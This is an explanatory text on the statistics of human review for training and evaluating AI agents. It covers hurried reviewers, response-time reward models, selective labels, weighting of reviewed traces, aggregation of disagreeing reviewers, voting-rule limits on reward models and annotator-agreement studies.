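Haste increases both errors equally when reviewers don't have the habit of approving, but when they do, it more than triples wrong approvals and leaves wrong denials unchanged. When a is 0.4, a starting point of 0.3 is already three quarters of the way to approval, so a little misleading evidence is enough to cause a wrong approval. A manager who checks only how often good refunds are approved would see no sign that the reviewers were rushing.

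Collecting more decisions on such actions won't remove this error. The shop's approval rate settles at 77%, and a classifier trained on those decisions gives the bad action a positive score of about 1.2. Taking a majority vote of three hurried reviewers makes the error more likely, since the majority approves the bad action 87% of the time if their errors are independent.

The good action still scores higher than the bad one when reviewers are equally hurried about both. The score misleads when a team uses it to decide whether an action is acceptable at all, or to compare actions that got different amounts of attention. With the same habit, careful reviewers approve a mildly good action (m = 0.2) only 74% of the time, less often than hurried reviewers approve the bad one.

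### Response times as extra information

Software can easily record how long a decision took, and several methods use this to learn how strongly people prefer one option to another. They rely on the model's prediction that people decide clear cases quickly. With a = 1, reviewers approve an action with m = 2 about 98% of the time and one with m = 3 almost 100% of the time, so telling the two apart by approval rate takes a great many decisions. But the average decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

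Decision times make it possible to recover drift (m) and caution (a) separately. If an approval counts as +1 and a denial as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals m/a in the drift-diffusion model with a neutral start. For the hurried reviewer of the good action, this is 0.38 divided by 0.15, or 2.5. Choices alone gave am = 0.4. Multiplying am by m/a gives m² = 1, so the drift is 1, its true value. Dividing am by m/a gives a² = 0.16, so the caution is 0.4, also its true value.

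Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) built an estimator on this ratio in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They applied it to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. After fitting the model to 100 of a person's choices, they predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model trained on choices alone.

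Sawarni and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models. The obvious method is to estimate the average time t for each comparison and find the reward gap r that makes r·t match the choices, but any error in t then carries over into r. Their loss includes a correction:

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2.$$

Y is the choice, T is the recorded time, and r̃ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, made from choices alone. The middle term cancels the main effect of a small error in t. For linear reward models, the paper proves that error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards under the usual choice-only method, but only polynomially under its own method.

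Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on random neural-network reward functions, with caution the same for every comparison in a run but unknown to the method. For caution values (a) from 0.5 to 2.5, the new loss reduced mean squared error by 29% to 50% compared with using choices alone, and reduced regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, by 14% to 20%. It also did better on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But in all these tests, including the one on images, they simulated the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model, so the results show that the method works if people behave as the model predicts.

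Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rely on a weaker assumption. They assume only that one annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same annotator's slower ones. Suppose an annotator settles one comparison in 10 seconds and another in 40. ResponseRank trains the reward model to make the first gap, s₁, larger than the second, s₂, and both larger than zero. It assigns this order the probability

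$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

Gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 give 42%, while swapping them gives 17%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the times. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

In simulations with 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry method's results with 61% to 83% of the data. The simulated annotators worked at different speeds. The gains were smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the response times, because it makes them noisy. In that case, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so using misleading times can be worse than using none.

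### Clear or unread?

A reviewer may answer quickly because the case was clear or because they barely read it. The ratio method above can distinguish these causes when caution is the same for every decision. If caution varies and the team uses m/a as the reward, haste exaggerates the reward instead of shrinking it. A fairly good action (m = 0.5) reviewed hastily (a = 0.4) scores 1.25, higher than a better action (m = 1) that scores 1 after a careful review (a = 1).

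The habit of approving does more damage. For the bad action with a = 0.4 and z = 0.3, the true drift is −1. A fit to choices alone that assumes a = 1 and a neutral start gives +0.6, and dividing the average choice by the average time gives +6.7. Both estimates have the wrong sign, but using response times makes the error much larger because approvals that start close to the boundary arrive quickly.

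In the drift-diffusion model, response times offer a clue to the habit. With a neutral start, right and wrong answers to the same case take equally long on average. Among careful reviewers with the habit (a = 1, z = 0.3), wrong approvals of the bad action take an average of 0.57 units of time, compared with 0.92 for correct denials. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan note that errors tend to come faster than correct answers in some difficult tasks, and extend their estimator to starting points that vary at random.

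Real response times have so far been a disappointing signal for training language models. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared chatbot answers, with four annotations per pair. They trained reward models on one annotation per pair, ranking the comparisons by different signals of preference strength, and tested the models on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models pick out good answers.

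| Signal of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own rating ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotations | 55.6% |

The times were no more useful than random numbers, perhaps partly because MultiPref's clock also ran while annotators answered extra questions and wrote justifications. Longer texts also took longer. The typical correlation between length and time for one annotator was 0.47, while the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08. The response-time result in the table compares times only within one annotator and among texts of similar length. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked everyone's times together, the reward model predicted held-out MultiPref choices less well than one trained on a random order. They suggest that this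 ranking may have wrongly treated poor work by some consistently fast annotators as strong preferences, or slow answers about long texts as weak ones. Agreement worked best, but it requires several annotations for each pair.

Other methods also have to make assumptions about caution. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to new kinds of people, but fixes the boundaries at plus and minus one half for everyone. Echenique and colleagues (2026) estimate one shared boundary from anonymous reviewers, each of whom may contribute only a single choice. On 13,793 real choices between payment now and payment later, their estimate of the average preference was closer to the target than the Bradley–Terry estimate (a cosine similarity of about 0.998 against 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match). But they prove that if caution differs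 between reviewers, their basic estimate of the boundary converges to the lowest one, so with enough data a small hurried minority would set the estimate for everybody. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as each type of task, which would help if differences in haste matched those groups.

A team can also check directly whether answers reflect a considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give only because the task demands one. A typical sign of a non-attitude is a different answer when the same person sees the item again. However, a reviewer who approves everything will pass this test. To catch that habit, the shop would need to slip some refunds it knows are wrong into the queue.

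### Labels that never existed

Even careful reviewers can judge only what reaches them, and some outcomes never happen. Selective labels are labels or outcomes that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two examples. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. The problem also occurs in medical testing, policing and content moderation, according to the survey in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

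Approval decisions create the same gap for agents. If the reviewer approves the kettle refund, the shop may later discover that the customer had made the same claim five times, but if the reviewer denies it, the shop never sees what would have followed. A model trained on outcomes therefore learns only about approved refunds. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes P(fraud | record), which the team wants, from P(fraud | record, approved), which the data provide.

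The fraud rate among approved requests can differ greatly from the rate among all requests when reviewers know something that the record leaves out. Suppose 100 refund requests look identical in the stored data, and 20 of them are fraudulent. The reviewer also sees customers' photographs, which the system doesn't keep, and denies 15 of the fraudulent requests along with 5 honest ones. Of the 80 approved requests, 5 are fraudulent, so a model trained on the approved requests will estimate the risk of fraud at about 6%. If the reviewer had caught more of the fraud, the estimate would be even lower. If the shop decides that 6% is low enough to do without the reviewer, it will pay all 20 fraudulent requests.

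Traces that never enter an annotation queue also lack labels, but this gap is easier to fix because someone can still label them while the records are kept. A reviewer can later judge whether denying a refund was reasonable on the evidence, but can't find out what the customer would have done with the money.

### Weighting the labels

A team that knows how it chose traces for review can correct for the choice. Suppose a shop's agent produces 10,000 traces in a month, and an automatic check flags 500 as suspicious. People review a random half of the flagged traces and a random 1% of the rest.

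| | Traces | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 250 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 95 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 345 | 102 | | 400 |

The raw error rate among reviewed traces is 102 out of 345, or 30%. This is a poor measure of the agent, because people mostly reviewed traces where they expected errors. If we treat every unreviewed trace as correct, much as a robot might treat the absence of an intervention as approval, the rate is 102 out of 10,000, or 1%.

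Inverse-probability weighting counts each reviewed trace as many times as needed to represent the similar traces that nobody reviewed. If trace i had a probability p of review, its weight is 1/p. A flagged trace had a probability of one half, so it counts twice, and an unflagged one counts 100 times. The estimated error rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i} = \frac{100/0.5 + 2/0.01}{10{,}000} = 4\%,$$

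where N is the number of traces and y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. By this estimate, half of all the errors are in traces that the automatic check considered fine. Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each example's loss by 1/p. Without them, the model would train on a mixture in which flagged traces make up 72% of the examples, although they are only 5% of the agent's work.

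### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for traces that had no chance of review. If the shop reviewed only flagged traces, it would have nothing to represent the other 9,500. A pipeline can also exclude traces by accident. For example, Datadog's automation rules pause when a queue is full, so traces that arrive during the pause have no chance of automatic selection. The nominal sampling rate then overstates the actual chance of selection, and weights based on it are wrong.

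Reviewing very few unflagged traces is nearly as bad as reviewing none. Half of the estimate above comes from two errors among the 95 unflagged traces. If the reviewers had happened to find one error there, the estimate would be 3%, and with four it would be 6%. Even if the flagged errors number exactly 200, a 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 2% to 9%. Mislabelling one of the 95 traces moves the estimate by a percentage point, and in training that trace would count 50 times as much as a flagged one. Teams sometimes cap the largest weights to limit these swings, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

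The probabilities must also account for everything that links the choice of traces to their errors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to determine its answers from selected labels. Among cases with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the true label, and every kind of case must have a chance of selection above some fixed positive minimum. A random sample meets the first condition by design, but traces that a manager adds by hand after hearing a colleague complain violate it unless the team records which ones they are and leaves them out of the estimate.

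Approval decisions usually break both conditions. Reviewers rely on details that the system doesn't store, and they may deny some kinds of request every time. A shop could approve a small random share of the low-value refunds it would otherwise deny and see what happens, but nobody would do this with a request to delete customer records.

Differences between reviewers can partly solve this problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on cases often being assigned to decision-makers more or less by chance. If a lenient reviewer and a strict one receive similar refund requests, the lenient one's approvals show the outcomes of some refunds that the strict one would have denied. For refunds that everyone denies, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from the shared decision itself. The rationale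 is that people who consistently agree are probably right, but an agent trained this way also learns any mistake they all make.

Weighting corrects for which traces people reviewed, but not for how well they reviewed them. If hurried reviewers missed half of the errors in both the flagged and the unflagged traces, the weighted rate would be 4% when the true rate was 8%.

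## Theory: combining reviewers who disagree

Two of the three kettle reviewers wanted the agent to ask for a photograph, and the third saw nothing wrong. The third may have missed something, or may think a shop should trust its customers. Most statistical methods for combining labels treat disagreement as error and use the votes to estimate the true answer. If the reviewers want different things, there may be no true answer, and combining their votes is more like holding an election.

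### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 refunds. They both call 86 correct and 2 wrong, and they split on the other 12, with each reviewer objecting alone to 6. They agree on 88%, which sounds high. But each of them calls 92% of refunds correct, so two people giving verdicts at random at that rate would agree 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p_o, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

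$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} = 0.18.$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If both reviewers had marked half of the refunds as wrong, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76, so kappas from queues with very different error rates are hard to compare.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers, who can be different people for each item. The calculation starts with the share of reviewer pairs that agree on each item, which is one in three for the kettle refund. Suppose the reviewers also unanimously pass two other refunds and unanimously fail a third. The average agreement over the four refunds is then 0.83. Seven of the twelve verdicts are passes, so chance agreement is (7/12)² + (5/12)² = 0.51, and kappa is 0.66.

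Kappa measures whether reviewers are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. Two reviewers who skip the same page of every trace may have a kappa of 1. Kappa also doesn't show which reviewer to believe when they disagree.

### Estimating who is right

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate reviewers' error rates, using errors in patient records as their example. Their model describes each reviewer by the probability of each verdict given each true answer. For approval decisions, each reviewer has two rates: how often they deny dangerous actions and how often they deny safe ones.

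Suppose the shop's agent asks to change the bank account for a customer's refund, and 10% of such requests are dangerous because they come from impostors. A careful reviewer denies 80% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones. Two hurried reviewers each deny 14% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones. The careful reviewer denies this request, and the hurried ones approve it.

| | If dangerous | If safe |
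|---|---|---|
| Before review | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Careful reviewer denies | × 0.80 | × 0.05 |
| First hurried reviewer approves | × 0.86 | × 0.97 |
| Second hurried reviewer approves | × 0.86 | × 0.97 |
| Product | 0.059 | 0.042 |

A majority vote would classify the request as safe, but the probability that it is dangerous is 0.059/(0.059 + 0.042), or 58%. The careful reviewer is 16 times as likely to deny a dangerous request as a safe one. The hurried reviewers approve almost everything, so their approvals are only weak evidence of safety.

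In practice nobody knows these rates in advance. The Dawid–Skene method estimates the rates and the true answers in turn:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every request, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as true, and calculate how common danger is and how often each reviewer denies dangerous and safe requests.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each request is dangerous, as in the table.
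4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities. The bank request now counts as 0.58 of a dangerous request and 0.42 of a safe one, so the careful reviewer gets 0.58 of a correct denial and 0.42 of a wrong one.

The process ends when the numbers stop changing. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this process to combine labels from two language models, with a limit of 100 rounds. When two labellers disagree, there is no majority, so the study set the starting rates from 400 examples that people had labelled. A shop could do the same with requests whose true answers it knows.

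Dawid–Skene can help a lot when reviewers differ in quality. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three annotators per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88% of the labels and majority vote 79%. Weighting votes by each annotator's overall reliability did no better than majority vote, because a single weight can't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. In a separate simulation without adversaries, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points. The simulated annotators also had fixed error rates, as the model assumes, whereas a real reviewer's error rates may change between a careful morning and a hurried evening.

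### When reviewers share mistakes

The method's most serious weakness is its assumption that reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states formally. Suppose the careful reviewer approves the next bank request and both hurried reviewers deny it. With the same rates as before, the model gives a 34% probability that the request is dangerous. But if the hurried reviewers read only the same automatic summary and always give the same verdict, the second denial adds no information, and the correct probability is 10%.

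Shared errors also distort the estimated rates. If two reviewers always agree, the method can rate them as nearly perfect and the careful reviewer as unreliable. Checks based on disagreement also miss shared errors. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes this problem with sending items to an auditor when a person and a model disagree.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which every judge is right more often than not, but on one class of items the judges tend to vote the same way, usually for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats a lopsided wrong vote as overwhelming evidence, so it gets a fixed share of these items wrong however many judges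 vote. If the method instead accounts for this pattern, it can recognise the class from the unusually strong agreement, whichever way the vote goes.

The paper also tests statistical models that estimate how judges' votes depend on one another. With six language models as judges, the most flexible statistical model was right on 90% of items in a relevance task, compared with 82% for a weighted vote and 80% for a simple majority. On judging summaries, the figures were 68%, 61% and 60%. The statistical models learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items. The experiments didn't include human reviewers, who may share errors for other reasons, such as a misleading instruction or a trace viewer that hides the same tool call from everyone.

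### Treating a difference in values as an error

Dawid–Skene can also rate people as unreliable when they simply hold a minority opinion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to two datasets in which large groups of people had rated content as safe or unsafe. The method gave one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than guessing. In both datasets, the raw split among ten raters was much closer to the whole group's split than the method's output was. This comparison takes the group's opinions as the target. If each item had a factually correct label, the method's answers might have been better.

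A team therefore has to decide what kind of question it is asking before it chooses a method. Whether a customer is an impostor has a true answer, but whether the shop should trust customers who report broken kettles either has none or has one that the team can't work out from the reviewers' error rates.

### How a reward model counts votes

Developers who train one reward model on everyone's comparisons are combining the reviewers' values, even if they don't mean to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the reviewer was. They prove that if the data cover every pair of options equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share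 of reviewers who prefer it to each alternative.

Suppose the agent can respond to a damage claim by refunding at once ("act"), requesting a photograph ("ask") or rejecting it ("refuse"). From best to worst, 60% of the reviewers rank these act, ask, refuse, and 40% rank them ask, refuse, act.

| | Preferred to act | Preferred to ask | Preferred to refuse | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
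| Act | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Ask | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority of reviewers prefer "act" to each alternative, but the fitted model ranks "ask" first. It predicts that reviewers will choose "ask" over "act" 58% of the time, when only 40% do. One score per option can't match all three comparisons, and the score for "ask" is raised because every reviewer prefers it to "refuse".

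If the queue leaves out comparisons between "ask" and "refuse", "act" ranks first, with a reward 0.41 above both alternatives. The top-ranked action changes when those comparisons are a third as common as each of the other two kinds. A team could easily drop them to save reviewers' time, since everybody gives the same answer. The agent would then start giving refunds without asking first, although no reviewer had changed their mind.

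"Ask" could be the right result, since it is everybody's first or second choice, while "act" is the last choice of 40%. Knowing how much each group cares would help decide between them, but comparisons don't record this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, if half of the reviewers prefer A and half prefer B, the data look the same whether A's supporters care three times as much as B's or the reverse.

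One example is a chatbot for college applicants, trained on feedback from mostly wealthy students. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which seriously harms the few who need them. The Borda result is harmless when the hidden context is random error of the same kind for every option, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit.

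### What no voting rule can do

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the 60% who want immediate refunds claim to prefer "refuse" to "ask". The average for "ask" falls from 70% to 40%, the average for "refuse" rises to 50%, and "act" wins with 60%. "Act" would win even if only a little over a third of this group lied. Paid annotators may have no reason to lie, but customers and employees might if they know that their ratings shape the agent.

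In this example, the order of "act" and "ask" changed although everyone's reported preference between those two stayed the same. A rule that never allows this satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy this condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator.

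Majority votes between pairs avoid the problem in the example, and a team can calculate them from the same preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that several voting rules need only these data, including one that counts how many pairwise contests each option wins, which would choose "act". But majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of reviewers rank the options act, ask, refuse, a third rank them ask, refuse, act, and a third rank them refuse, act, ask, then two thirds prefer act to ask, two thirds prefer ask to refuse, and two thirds prefer refuse to act. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that a cleverer rule can't prevent strategic voting either. If a rule doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more options, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

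One reply is that the agent must choose an action even when reviewers disagree, because doing nothing while a customer waits for a refund amounts to refusing it. The theorems rule out a perfect method of combining reviews, but some methods are better than others for a given purpose, and a team can at least choose one deliberately.

Real disagreements may also be more orderly than the theorems assume. Suppose three reviewers want the agent to request photographs for claims above 20, 50 and 200 dollars respectively, and each prefers limits closer to their own. The middle limit, 50 dollars, beats any other in a majority vote, and no reviewer can gain by exaggerating.

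Several answers to a prompt are often acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* by Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged three chatbot answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval. Chua and colleagues attribute this to coexisting cultural and historical frames. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957 or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories. But the 79% figure is weak evidence for that explanation, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure does show that choosing a single winner for training can discard many answers that most people would accept.

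### Alternatives to a single score

A reward model can predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, so that an option people disagree about gets a wide spread. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Developers can then look at the divisive cases, or train the agent to avoid answers that might be very bad.

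The paper tested this on comparisons labelled partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each. On 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that predicted ten-level distributions did so 32% of the time when it compared averages, but only 13% when it compared near-worst cases (the lowest 1% of each distribution). Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from comparing near-worst cases, which requires a predicted distribution. The drawback of this cautious rule is that it gives people who strongly dislike an option more influence than those who like it. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices, not chatbots trained on them.

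Learning a distribution takes more labels. Kohli trained small language models on a dataset with 100 judgements per item about whether one sentence follows from another. About 10 judgements per item gave most of the improvement in matching people's overall split, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Standard accuracy scores may not show whether a model has learned which items divide people. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% for a model that predicts a distribution over ratings and can represent a split opinion with two peaks. But accuracy on preference benchmarks measures how often the model picks the preferred answer, so the gains don't show that the peaks match real disagreements.

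Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group and protect the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds the groups with a loop like the one in Dawid–Skene. The loop assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. The policy then trains at each step on the reward of whichever group currently does worst.

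The MaxMin experiments show that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. With two equal groups of simulated users, it predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing. A policy trained with such a skewed reward model beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's, while the MaxMin policy scored 58% and 60%. GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers. The method was also given the number of groups in advance, and real reviewers may not divide so neatly into two.

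The paper also proves that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of a group's ideal, and that the shortfall is larger for a small or distinctive group. It calls this an impossibility result, but when groups have different ideals, any shared policy must fall short of some group's ideal, including the policy that MaxMin produces.

A deeper difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the level of each group's rewards, so they can't show which group is worst off. Suppose each group in the refund example gets a reward of 2 from its first choice, 1 from its second and 0 from its third. Ignoring the drift penalty, the worst-off group does best if the agent refunds at once a third of the time and asks for a photograph otherwise, which gives both groups an average of 1.33. Adding 1 to each of the 40% group's rewards fits the data equally well, but the agent should then refund at once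 two thirds of the time. Under either policy, customers with identical claims would get different treatment.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of whose views count explicit by having a developer decide how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. A model predicts how each annotator would judge a new case. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, averages their predicted verdicts and reports the median of those averages. A shop could reserve seats for fraud staff, support workers and customers, then see whether a different mix would change the verdict on the kettle. The method needs personal information about each annotator and enough of their labels to predict their judgement. Someone must also defend the allocation of seats, and the jurors never see the case themselves.

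The shop could also settle the question in writing. It might require a photograph for damage claims above 40 dollars, have a senior reviewer decide disputed cases, and add each ruling to the policy. Customers with similar claims then get similar treatment, and anyone who objects has a specific rule to challenge. But minority views disappear from the labels once the policy is set, and the person who writes it has far more influence than any reviewer. The rules also won't cover every case. The reviewers' kappa will probably rise as they learn the rulings, but it would rise just as much if the rulings were wrong.

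## Annotation studies: how far reviewers agree, and why they differ

Annotation studies measure how often reviewers disagree by giving several people the same items and comparing their labels. Finding out why they disagree requires further evidence, such as interviews or a second round of labels from the same people.

### The first preference datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers hired people to choose the better of two summaries. The labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, and the researchers agreed among themselves about as often (73%). The researchers' agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same model and 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. It rose to 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

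*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, whom the researchers had screened with a test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate, unscreened group agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported agreement of only about 63% between its researchers and crowdworkers. Anthropic had let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had not selected them for agreement.

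Whether 63% is a failure depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the developers' judgement, a label the developers would reject is an error. If annotators provide independent evidence about what is helpful, their disagreement shows how uncertain the answer is. If they have the authority to decide how the model should behave, disagreement is a split vote. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 work under the evidence model.

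Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. This level of agreement also limits how well any reward model can predict one person's choices. If all comparisons were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each person picked the more popular answer 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would also be right 84% of the time. If everyone agreed on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of other labellers' choices, so they may have had little room to improve.

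### Recent figures

More recent studies cover longer and more specialised outputs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts compare long reports that AI agents had researched and written. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) concerns an agent for dementia care, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares chatbot answers to general questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had people rate how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people judge which arguments were more persuasive. Several of these studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can also handle ordered scales and missing ratings.

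| Task | People and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better research report (Lv and colleagues) | 16 experts, at least 3 per pair, 5,651 pairs | 71.4%, kappa 0.43 |
| Better dementia-care dialogue (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | 3 raters per pair, 400 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| Better chatbot answer (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*) | 5 annotators, 120 pairs | Alpha 0.47 |
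| Support for the user's agency (*HumanAgencyBench*) | 468 crowdworkers, about 5 per answer, 900 answers | Alpha 0.32 between each person and the average of the others |
| More persuasive argument (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | People who passed two attention checks (n = 288) | 56%, alpha 0.12 |

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose items and annotators. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, so the experts had to choose between reports of similar quality. The chatbot study started with six annotators and left one out for agreeing less with the others, which by itself raises the alpha. Of the remaining disagreements, 63% were between an annotator who called a tie and one who chose a winner. When two annotators both chose a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

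Agreement also depends on the topic. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories. Alpha was 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning but averaged 0.28 across the seven least reliable tasks.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't prevent a stable average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The two halves gave nearly the same overall results, with a reliability of about 0.97. A team can use such an average to learn what people prefer overall, but not to decide an individual case.

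### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts would do better than crowdworkers on a subject where mistakes are dangerous. They wrote synthetic messages as if from people with mental-health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. Four language models produced 360 answers. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it. The scales covered severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps and "boundaries" (how clearly the answer stated an AI's limits). Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

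The paper measures reliability mainly by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from random error and differences between raters. Under the guidelines the paper follows, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 for all ratings together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

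Reviewers disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from the group's average by 0.60 points, and least about answers on ADHD, where they differed by 0.46. The gap between suicide and ADHD was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02) but small on a five-point scale.

Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, a lopsided split that carelessness alone should not produce. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on boundaries. In interviews after the rating, C explained that a high score required the answer to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Across the ratings, A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C whether it suited the person's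 culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical frameworks, and that an average of their scores doesn't represent the judgement of any of them.

The case is strongest for boundaries, where the ratings show a clear pattern and the interviews explain it. Even there, the psychiatrists disagreed partly about what the question meant. A team could ask separately whether an answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both, and the team could then decide openly which to require.

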